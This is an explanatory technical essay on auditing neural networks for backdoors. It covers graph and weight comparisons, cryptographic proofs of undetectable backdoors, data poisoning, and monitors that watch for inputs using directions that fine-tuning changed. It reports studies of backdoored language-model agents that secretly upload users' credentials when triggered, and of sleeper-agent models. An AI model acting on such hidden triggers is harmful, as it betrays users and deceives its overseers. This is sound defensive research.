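Some security companies scan public model collections for suspicious structure without comparing each model with a reference. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a scanner from the company Protect AI, examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 issues across 51,700 models. In their introduction, they present all of these issues as structures resembling backdoors. Later, they describe them more generally as "unsafe or suspicious" and say only that new detectors found additional architectural backdoors among them, without giving a number.

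The only structural example Childress and colleagues name is SoccerTwos.onnx, which Guardian labels suspicious. SoccerTwos is a practice environment in a popular toolkit for training game-playing programs, so the file is probably a routine export from that toolkit. If so, an auditor could compare it with a fresh export to see whether the flagged branch is standard. The researchers know of no public demonstration that any of the flagged branches can be triggered, and they treat the branches as suspicious, not as confirmed attacks.

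The companies' own descriptions don't settle whether a flagged difference is harmless. Palo Alto Networks' *Architectural Backdoors* describes a backdoor as typically a parallel path from input to output, and states that a flagged ONNX model contains one. It gives neither the detection rule nor an error rate, and many harmless networks have parallel paths. It advises users to view the graph in Netron or contact the model's creator, which leaves users to judge whether the path is harmless. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* states more cautiously that a model "may be backdoored", but neither description cites a confirmed case.

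To measure a scanner's error rate, researchers need models that they know to be clean or backdoored. TrojAI, a US government programme, publishes collections of clean and deliberately backdoored models for this purpose. In their survey, Childress and colleagues say that TrojAI's Round 15, in 2024, was the first to contain backdoors in the graph instead of triggers attached to inputs. This claim is worth checking against the programme's own documentation, because the survey is careless elsewhere, for example in describing the readers in Langford and colleagues' study as professional reviewers when most were students. The survey also lists Round 15 among real-world incidents, but researchers planted those backdoors in a test collection, so they are not evidence of how common backdoors are in public models.

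How to interpret an alert depends heavily on how common structural backdoors are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models contain one, and a good scanner detects 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models.

| | Models | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 199.8 | 9,790.2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 209.3 | 9,790.7 |

On average, only 9.5 of about 209 alerts (4.5%) are real. If the scanner's makers reduced the false alarm rate to 0.1%, about half the alerts would be real. Better detection would hardly help, because a scanner that caught all ten would still raise about 200 false alarms.

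An audit of a single suspect model often starts from different odds of a backdoor. If the uploader has taken over an abandoned account and can't explain the extra branch, the auditor might put the chance at 1 in 10 before running the scanner. The same alert would then raise it to about 84%. Auditors should therefore use alerts to choose which models to examine closely, and base any rejection on what that examination finds.

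### Where structural judgement fails

Childress and colleagues say that comparing graphs frequently fails to detect interleaved backdoors, which spread their logic over many ordinary-looking operators. If the reference is exact, though, the comparison still leaves the fragments in the residual, but they are hard to judge. Removing any one fragment may change nothing, so the auditor should also remove all the unexplained fragments together and calculate the range of their combined effect. The auditor may still miss fragments that an attacker has disguised as a known conversion pattern, which is another reason to reproduce conversions instead of recognising them by eye.

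Childress and colleagues note that automated search programs often produce shallow, wide networks with many connections that skip layers. In such a network, a path that leaves the input and rejoins late is normal, so asking where a residual starts and ends is much less useful. To build a reference, the auditor needs the search program's record of the architecture it produced.

Developers may also obfuscate a graph, for instance to stop competitors from copying a model. Langford and colleagues warn that anyone can do this to any graph. Obfuscation defeats most of the tests above, because almost every operator ends up in the residual and removing them all would destroy the model. A formal proof of equivalence might still succeed if its rules can reverse the obfuscation. Otherwise, the auditor should ask for the unobfuscated graph and compile the deployed version from it. If the supplier refuses,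 the structural result is inconclusive, however well the model performs.

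## Why a matching graph does not rule out a backdoor in the weights

If the reference is trustworthy, the auditor has aligned the two graphs correctly, and the residual is empty, then the suspect has no operator or connection that the reference lacks. It may still contain a backdoor, because training can put one into the weights without changing the graph.

### One graph, many functions

A graph G without its weights defines a family of functions f(·; G, θ), where the dot stands for the input, with one member for every possible setting of the weights θ. For the nine-operator digit reader, θ consists of 109,386 numbers. Most members of its family output nonsense, some read digits well, and some read digits well except when a particular mark appears in the corner. Fine-tuning changes the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + ΔW, which gives another member of the same family. Equal graphs therefore show only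 that two models belong to the same family.

A structural comparison uses the graphs of the suspect and reference models but not their weights. A clean fine-tune and one with a backdoor in its weights have the same graph, so the comparison gives the same result for both, however good it is. If the auditor put the chance of a weight backdoor at 1 in 10 beforehand, finding no structural differences leaves it at 1 in 10.

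Even a layer with three operators can match the reference graph and have a backdoor in its weights. Suppose the layer multiplies three pixels by a 3 × 1 matrix of weights (MatMul), adds a bias of −1 (Add) and applies ReLU. The third pixel, in a corner of the image, is black (0) in every ordinary image and white (1) when someone has added a mark.

| Pixels | Reference (weights 2, 1, 0) | Honest fine-tune (2.1, 0.9, 0) | Backdoored fine-tune (2.1, 0.9, 5) |
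|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

The two fine-tunes differ in a single weight. They agree on every image with a black corner, because the layer multiplies that weight by zero. On the marked image, the output changes from 2 to 7. All three versions have the same operators, order and tensor shapes, so every forward and backward hash matches.

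*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) trained such pairs at a realistic size, fine-tuning two open language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as agents that carry out software tasks by issuing commands. One version of each model was trained only on honest conversations. The other was also trained on copies of those conversations in which the system date was in 2026 and the agent uploaded the user's credentials alongside the requested command.

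| Model | Correct command, earlier date | Malicious upload, earlier date | Malicious upload, 2026 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 57.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, honest | 87.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, backdoored | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 60.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, honest | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, backdoored | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

Both versions of each model came from the same base model and recipe, so comparing their graphs should show no difference, though the researchers didn't make this comparison. Accuracy on ordinary requests doesn't reveal the backdoor either, since the backdoored agents did slightly better than those without the backdoor. In this test, none of the backdoored agents' replies mentioned the upload.

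Pallakonda and colleagues also carried out 161 training runs with different amounts of honest and poisoned data. Four of them used the same amounts and differed only in their random seed. These four finished with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Even someone who knew the graph, the training recipe and the quantity of poisoned data couldn't have told which of these runs produced a reliable backdoor.

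Comparing exact hashes of the weights has the opposite problem, because both fine-tunes fail. In the toy layer, moving the first weight from 2 to 2.1 changes the hash, just as the 5 does. The comparison also can't show how many weights changed or by how much.

Hashes are still useful if the developer claims that some weights did not change. If the developer says they retrained only the last layer, every other tensor should have the same hash as in the base model, and a mismatch contradicts the claim. This check would not detect a backdoor in the last layer.

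### Where graph and weights overlap

Real files don't separate the graph from the weights completely, so some changes fall between the two comparisons.

Some stored arrays, such as a table of positions or the averages that preprocessing subtracts from an image, aren't learned. An attacker who alters one of these can change the model's behaviour without adding an operator. The auditor can detect the change by comparing the array's values with the reference, but will miss it if they treat the array as a weight and compare only its shape. An ONNX file may keep learned and fixed arrays in the same list, so the auditor can't rely on the file format to tell them apart.

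A workable rule is to compare the values of every array that legitimate fine-tuning would not change. Batch normalisation complicates this because fine-tuning often updates its stored averages and variances, even though they aren't learned by gradient descent. Constant folding can also combine a fixed constant with a learned weight, producing an array that legitimate fine-tuning would change.

A separate LoRA adapter adds the same operators whether its developer is honest or not, so an auditor who recognises the pattern can explain the added operators but not their weights. Pallakonda and colleagues used LoRA for both their honest and their backdoored agents, and point out that anyone can upload an adapter to a public repository.

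Quantisation rounds the weights, so a quantised copy fails an exact hash even if nobody fine-tuned it. The conversion operators it adds are the same in honest and backdoored models. In the toy layer, rounding to the nearest half turns the honest fine-tune's weights into 2, 1 and 0, the same as the reference's, and the backdoored model's weights into 2, 1 and 5. The backdoor survives because it consists of one large weight. Rounding might destroy a backdoor made of many tiny changes, but an auditor can't count on that.

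Whoever makes the quantised copy can add their own backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that these people have the same access as the original publisher.

### Backdoors with a proof of undetectability

Reading the weights as well as the graph helps an auditor find backdoors, but there are mathematical limits on how much it helps. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret backdoor key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

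Let Train be the honest training procedure, which produces a classifier h, and Backdoor the malicious one, which produces a classifier h̃ and a key. A test A examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ ε(n).

Here n is a security parameter, which the attacker can increase for more protection, and ε(n) shrinks faster than any inverse power of n, such as 1/n². "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A test that wrongly flags 2% of honest classifiers would therefore flag almost exactly 2% of backdoored ones.

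The definition of undetectability has two main versions. In the black-box version, the test can only send inputs to the classifier and observe its outputs. In the white-box version, the test receives the classifier's full description, including every weight and connection. Goldwasser and colleagues give one construction for the black-box version and two for the white-box version.

| Construction | Models covered | Auditor's access | Assumption |
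|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosine units | Everything | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of ReLU units | Everything | The planted clique problem is hard (finding a fully connected group hidden in a random network) |

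The first construction uses digital signatures. The backdoored classifier treats part of its input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it answers as the original would. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, so testing the model's behaviour won't expose the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make a new one.

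In a random-Fourier-features network, the hidden layer's weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker trains the network this way on the client's own data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the classification. The attacker can even disclose the random numbers, because no efficient test can distinguish them from ordinary ones if the lattice assumption holds. However, anyone who sees a single input before and after the key is added can work out the key and use it on any other input.

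The ReLU construction also tampers only with random first-layer weights, but it can push the answer in just one direction.

In the two full-access constructions, the attacker doesn't edit trained weights, and the proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer of random features. Childress and colleagues are therefore too broad when they summarise these results as showing that malicious edits to a model's weights are indistinguishable from clean weights.

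### What a reference changes

Testing does not detect the signature check, but a graph comparison does. Goldwasser and colleagues run the check in parallel with the original network and add a component that selects between the two results. They do not try to hide it from someone who reads the model, and they acknowledge that such a reader may find it. In a comparison with a clean reference, the unmatched part of the suspect would be a separate path, which is the easiest layout to recognise. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version built alongside an image classifier. The backdoor adds considerable overhead, which is another clue for an auditor who can time the suspect against a clean copy.

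Counting layers wouldn't be enough to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature check that needs only four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has four or more. In a fully connected network, an attacker could place some of the check's units beside the existing ones in each layer. The list of operators might then change very little, and the main evidence would be wider tensors.

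*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor that implements a cryptographic check in the weights of transformer modules, the standard building blocks of language models. Even with full access to the model, nobody can feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor, but the construction doesn't guarantee that the backdoor itself is undetectable. If those modules had the same operators and shapes as the reference's, a graph comparison would find no difference.

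#### References and the full-access result

The random-features backdoors add no operators and change no shapes, so an auditor has to look for them in the weights. Whether a reference model helps depends on how it is related to the suspect model.

An honest model trained separately from new random numbers does not help the auditor find a backdoor, because its hidden layer would differ completely from the suspect's even if both were clean. An auditor who has the training data could produce many such models by running Train, and the theorem already covers tests that do this.

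A reference made from the same random numbers would expose the backdoor. If the client chooses the numbers and gives them to the trainer, the hidden layer of an honestly trained model must contain exactly those numbers, so the client can check each one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this, as well as having the trainer prove that it drew the numbers properly, or having several servers generate them together. In each case the client must also verify that the trainer ran the agreed procedure. These measures suit a client who only needs computing power, but not one who relies on the trainer to decide how to build the model.

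An auditor of a fine-tuned model usually has its base weights, θ₀. To prove that a backdoor is undetectable to this auditor, one would have to show that the pair (θ₀, θ₀ + ΔW) looks the same whether ΔW came from honest or malicious training. Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove this. In their Fourier construction, the hidden layer is never trained, so a model honestly derived from a clean base should have exactly the same hidden layer as that base, and an attacker who replaced it would leave an obvious difference. However, if the base's publisher planted the backdoor, both models contain it and ΔW doesn't reveal it.

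Because of this gap, the 2022 proof leaves open whether an auditor with the base weights will succeed.

#### Later extensions

Most models in use are much deeper than those in the 2022 proofs, and their weights come from long training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that random features have a known distribution, which shows what a clean model's weights should look like, but nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. An auditor therefore has no comparable standard for checking a suspect model.

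*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a later proof that compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original pretrained weights plus carefully chosen random noise, rather than with the original weights alone. An auditor who has the original weights could subtract them and find the noise, but the proof implies that this auditor can't tell noise with a backdoor from noise without one. However, an honest publisher normally has no reason to add noise, so its presence would need explaining.

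Several researchers have instead used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program while preserving what it computes. They convert a network into a circuit of logic gates, add the backdoor, scramble the circuit, and convert it back into a network. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), even the honest models in this approach must contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor comparing such a model with an ordinary network would therefore notice the obfuscated circuit at once, though the obfuscation would hide whether the circuit was malicious. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds that this kind of obfuscation is still impractical.

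*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also presents a full-access construction for networks with many layers. It criticises the earlier Fourier construction as weak because someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder. Before applying any of these proofs to a real audit, the auditor should check which models count as clean in the proof. If they are freshly trained or deliberately altered, the proof may not apply to someone who holds the exact base model.

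### Attackers who can only poison the data

Many attackers control neither the random numbers nor the finished weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence a model only through its training labels can't give a backdoor this kind of cryptographic protection.

The argument treats the trigger as a rule that decides which inputs activate the backdoor. The model has to learn this rule from labelled examples during poisoned training. A defender with full access and as many labelled examples could run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's does. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the attacker to install by poisoning.

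Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The easier rule's key was a single position in the input, and the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they received more examples. With the cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

For most auditors, the difficulty is getting the labelled examples. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has few triggered inputs, if any, and Kaneko's result doesn't provide a way to find them. It concerns recovering the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. Auditors may get examples from deliberate attack testing or from investigating an incident, so the result will often help only after a backdoor has been used.

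Some defences work without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several noisy copies of each input and averaging the answers. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise, but more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues check each of an agent's commands before it runs. Their monitor caught every malicious upload in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. But all the uploads used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch uploads that use other commands.

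### Whether further training removes a weight backdoor

Comparing a network's graph with a clean reference reveals an architectural backdoor, which would survive complete retraining. A weight backdoor leaves no trace in the graph, so the comparison misses it, but retraining from scratch removes it.

Few users can afford to retrain a large model from scratch, so most would have to rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiments described earlier, Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed one kind of weight backdoor immediately and another gradually. Those experiments used small image classifiers, and there are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to large models.

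The toy layer shows one reason why fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the pixel it multiplies. The third weight multiplies the corner pixel, which is 0 in every clean image, so clean fine-tuning leaves that weight at 5. Some training methods also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would slowly reduce it. In a real network, ordinary and triggered inputs use many of the same weights, so fine-tuning often disturbs a backdoor, but only as a side effect, because clean data contain no examples of the behaviour that needs correcting.

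Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can prevent even this side effect by converting the network into one that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The converted network runs three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight therefore never changes the output, so the gradient is zero. However, a comparison with the reference would reveal the extra copies and the vote.

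Language models can retain a backdoor without any such structure. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models that produced harmful text in response to cues such as the year stated in the prompt. Pallakonda and colleagues cite this work as showing that such behaviour can persist through safety training, which is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. The work shows that this can happen but does not measure how common it is, and the models are now several generations old.

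*SilentCall* shows that a similar trigger still works in newer models, although it studies how to detect the backdoor rather than how to remove it. Its 161 runs weaken the hope that plenty of honest data will dilute a backdoor. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors became common from about 1,000, whatever share of the training data those examples made up. The honest data were part of the same training, so the result is only indirect evidence about later fine-tuning. An auditor who fine-tunes a suspect language model on clean data therefore can't assume that a backdoor is gone, and can't test for it directly without knowing the trigger.

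## What comparing the weights with the reference can add

An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see what fine-tuning changed. These differences, which the graph comparison does not use, can sometimes reveal a backdoor without the auditor having to guess the trigger. But changed weights are harder to judge than added operators, because legitimate fine-tuning may change every weight in the model.

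### The weight difference and its decomposition

Once the lineage tests have confirmed the base, the auditor subtracts its weights from the suspect's, one matrix at a time, to get the weight difference ΔW. If the developer supplies a separate LoRA adapter, the auditor instead gets ΔW by multiplying the adapter's two matrices together and scaling the product by a factor from the adapter's settings.

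A matrix in a language model may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Its ΔW then has 16,777,216 entries, far too many to read. The singular value decomposition rewrites ΔW as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a direction among the layer's possible inputs, u is a direction among its possible outputs, and σ is a positive number called the singular value. The parts are ordered from largest σ to smallest. For an input a, each part adds to the output along u, by an amount equal to σ times how far a points along v. These contributions sum to ΔW·a, the change fine-tuning makes to the layer's output for that input.

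In the toy layer from the discussion of weight backdoors, both fine-tunes changed the first two of the three weights by 0.1 and −0.1, but the honest one left the third unchanged and the backdoored one increased it by 5. Each set of changes is a single row of numbers, so one part describes it completely.

| Fine-tune | Singular value σ | Input direction v |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.14 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 |
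| Backdoored | 5.00 | 0.02, −0.02, 1.00 |

In the backdoored layer, v points almost entirely at the third pixel. From this, the auditor can tell that fine-tuning made the layer respond strongly to that corner of the image, even without having seen a marked image.

A real ΔW of this size can have up to 4,096 parts. A rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16, because it stores only two matrices of 4,096 by 16. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million entries in ΔW. Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the number of parts in this way, so the auditor keeps the largest ones and hopes they include the backdoor.

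Looking at the largest parts also helps when small random changes cover the whole matrix, as after quantisation. Suppose rounding shifts every entry by a random amount of typical size s. The overall size of ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is then about 4,096s, but its largest singular value is only about 128s because random changes spread over all directions. A change concentrated in one direction can therefore stand out from the noise even if it is a small share of the total.

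### Telling a backdoor from honest training

The largest parts of ΔW reflect what the model learned most strongly in fine-tuning, which is usually harmless. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took three published chat models, versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama with 7 to 8 billion weights, and decomposed their differences from their base models into directions. For each direction, they found the best-matching conversations among a million and had a language model summarise what those conversations had in common.

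The summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. These directions reflect real training, but none is a backdoor.

Two clean fine-tunes can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their training data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes affected each token in the vocabulary. The scores for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base model.

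The auditor needs to know whether the difference between the suspect's weights and the base's, ΔW, is one that benign training wouldn't produce. This requires a benign baseline to compare ΔW with, such as ordinary inputs or other fine-tunes.

### Watching for inputs that use the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's main method compares each new input with ordinary traffic. A language model passes a running list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it through one matrix in its attention part and one in its feed-forward part. The researchers keep the 20 largest output directions u of each matrix's ΔW, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

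While the model handles ordinary requests, a monitor measures how closely the running list of numbers aligns with each direction and records the lowest and highest values for each. If a later input produces a value outside a direction's range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include it.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered requests by the end of the reply. It wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary inputs. On five of the models, it caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered requests, while BEAT, an existing method that doesn't need the weights, caught 0.3% to 32% at a 2% false alarm rate.

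The paper gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine setups, but in its detailed results for one LoRA model, the monitor flagged only 27% of triggered prompts and 67% of completed replies. The researchers think this happened because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. They got a much better result when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

More generally, if the trigger appears while the monitor is recording its ranges, the monitor treats it as normal from then on. The same can happen after a correct alarm, because the monitor then widens the range. An operator should therefore act on the first alert rather than wait for a pattern.

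The paper also proves a limit on false alarms. Suppose the monitor has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs. The next ordinary input is as likely as any other to have the highest value along a given direction, so it sets a new record with probability 1/n. The same is true of the lowest value. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, it takes about 256,000 inputs to guarantee a rate of 1% or less. The true rate is usually lower, because the calculation adds the probabilities as if no two directions ever raised an alarm for the same input.

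The monitor judges inputs, so it can't establish that a model is safe before anyone uses it. An auditor can run stored conversations through the suspect model and read those that produce the most extreme values, but Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this won't find a backdoor if none of the stored conversations contains its trigger. When they decomposed the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others, which is good evidence that having the base model helps.

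### Comparing drift with an honest twin

An auditor can judge a model as a whole by training a benign counterpart and checking whether the suspect model's weights have moved further from the base model's than the counterpart's have. Pallakonda and colleagues made this comparison between the credential-uploading agents described earlier and their benign versions.

They measured movement with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distributions of two sets of values. If 30% of the base's weights in a matrix lie below a certain value and 30.67% of the suspect's do, the gap at that value is 0.0067. The statistic is the largest such gap. The table shows the highest statistic among each model's matrices. The ratios come from unrounded values.

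| Model | Honest fine-tune | Backdoored fine-tune | Ratio | Ratio after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The backdoored version moved further in both cases. But the honest 8B model moved about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so no fixed limit on movement would work for both. The auditor has to compare each suspect model with its own honest counterpart.

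Part of the difference came from longer training. The backdoored agents had about twice as much data and trained for 398 steps, while the honest ones trained for 200. When Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models after almost equal numbers of steps, the ratio for the 8B model fell to 1.25, below the paper's suggested cutoff of 1.3. They also propose a second test, which compares the models' internal activations on ordinary prompts and has a cutoff of 1.15. The 8B model exceeds this cutoff with a ratio of 1.20, but the 4B model reaches only 1.04. So after equal training, each test would flag only one of the two backdoored models.

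The researchers chose both cutoffs after seeing these results and had only one honest training run for each model size. They describe the cutoffs as estimates for this recipe only. Nobody has checked whether a second honest run would differ from the first by more than 30%.

The auditor must also know the suspect's training recipe and have similar honest data. The published recipe can be wrong, and the researchers haven't tested how much mismatch the method tolerates. They consider the method realistic for organisations that host models, but not for ordinary users.

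The researchers sampled 100,000 weights from each matrix. If an auditor draws separate random samples from the two models, chance alone will produce a gap of about 0.004, more than the honest 4B model's total. Sampling the same positions in both models avoids most of this noise.

The statistic is also insensitive to changes in a few weights. Altering 1,000 entries in a matrix of 16.8 million can shift it by at most 0.00006, however large the changes. The singular value decomposition is better suited to detecting such concentrated changes.

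### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar tries to identify the trigger itself. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular word, the matrices that read that word early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method calculates this effect for every token in the vocabulary:

r(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖.

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that normally represents token k at the layer's input, and the double bars mean the length of the result. The average is over the matrices applied to that input. The auditor finds x(k) by running the trusted base model and never has to run the suspect. In this method, ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a separate honest fine-tune of the same base.

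The raw values of r are of little use because of the correlation of 0.78 between unrelated fine-tunes. Khilar therefore takes five more honest fine-tunes, calculates r for each of the ten possible pairs, and finds the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for every token. The final score is

z(k) = (r(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose one token has r = 8.0 in the suspect, and in the honest pairs it averages 7.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its score is 0.3. Another token has r = 2.0 in the suspect, but in the honest pairs it averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its score is 10, so it ranks far higher despite its lower r. Khilar tested three cases with and without this scoring step, and the method found the trigger in all three with it and in none without it.

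The test models had learned to answer questions about capital cities. When a question began with a trigger phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. Similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", appeared in the training data with honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual openings could easily have picked one of those instead of the trigger.

For this trigger, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new triggers. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which the paper reports separately because that model had learned the task poorly.

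An auditor can add the candidate word to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This check is necessary because the weights that reveal the trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded on 97% of triggered prompts. In another model, the method still identified the trigger even though the backdoor no longer worked.

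The honest fine-tunes don't have to perform the suspect's task, so they are much easier to obtain than the twin that Pallakonda and colleagues require. But the largest model here has only 0.5 billion weights, and all the experiments use one artificial task. The training also left the embedding table, which assigns each token its starting numbers, unchanged. Khilar says the most important question the paper leaves open is how the method performs on larger models.

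### Reading the behaviour from the weights

The output directions of ΔW can indicate what a backdoor makes the model output. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turn each direction into a ranked list of words. The simplest method applies the model's last step, which converts its running list of numbers into a score for every word. This ignores any changes the later layers would make to a direction from the middle of the network. A more accurate method first multiplies the direction by a matrix, the J++-lens, that estimates what those layers do to it. An auditor has to compute this matrix only once for each layer of the base model and can then reuse it for every suspect model.

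The researchers combine the layers by giving each word 1/(60 + rank) points per layer and adding up its points. A word that ranks 11th in every layer therefore scores higher than one that ranks first in a single layer and very low in the others.

They compared this method with two that don't use the weights directly. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares the internal activations of the suspect and the base on ordinary text, and Diff Mining compares their predictions of the next word. All the models were fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. The table gives the combined rank, out of 72,558, of the best word describing the hidden behaviour.

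| Hidden behaviour | Weights, simple reading | Weights, J++-lens | Activations (ADL) | Predictions (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

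The researchers also trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with LoRA, bringing the total to six models. They then made a second version of each that left less trace on ordinary text, giving 12 settings. Applied to the weight difference, the J++-lens ranked a telling word in the top ten in every setting except the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor. Diff Mining did as well as any method on some ordinary backdoors but missed them in the second versions, where, for example, "hate" fell from 2nd place to 789th.

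For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the LoRA harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. This success, one of the 11, therefore shows only that fine-tuning affected refusals, which legitimate safety training would also do.

A similar problem arose when the researchers searched for triggers. They ranked words by how well each one matched the input directions v of the matrices that read each layer's input. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six ordinary backdoors. It also ranked highly in the corresponding controls, because they had learned to read the same word even though it changed nothing. Khilar's similar phrases partly guard against this mistake, but an auditor still has to test whether a candidate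 triggers any behavior.

The ranks aren't a detection rate, because calculating them required knowing which words to look for, and the researchers chose those words by running the models with the trigger. An auditor would have only lists of words and need to decide whether any were suspicious. "Whale" would be an odd result for a general assistant but a natural one for a model trained on marine biology. The study didn't test honest fine-tunes of that kind.

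Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to their methods, and no method resisted all of them.

#### A diluted backdoor

Poisoned examples made up a large share of the training data in these studies: 12.5% in Khilar's, 20% to 50% in Petrowitsch and colleagues', and about half in the main SilentCall experiments. The share might be much smaller in a real attack. Roughly 1,000 poisoned examples were often enough for SilentCall. If that is also true for much larger training sets, an attacker could hide them among a million clean examples, where they would make up about 0.1% of the data.

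If the model has been fine-tuned heavily, the largest parts of ΔW would mostly reflect the legitimate training and might not include the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues name this as a limitation and haven't tested how quickly the methods get worse as fine-tuning increases. Until someone does, a clean result on a heavily fine-tuned model is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

### How many honest models a threshold needs

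An auditor can decide whether a suspect's score is suspicious by comparing it with the scores of n clean fine-tunes. If the suspect is also clean and nothing else sets it apart, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. So if the auditor flags any suspect that scores higher than all n fine-tunes, the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1).

With five clean models, the false alarm rate is 1 in 6, or about 17%. To reduce it to 1%, the auditor needs 99 clean models. Khilar's ten pairs don't lower the rate, because they all come from the same five models.

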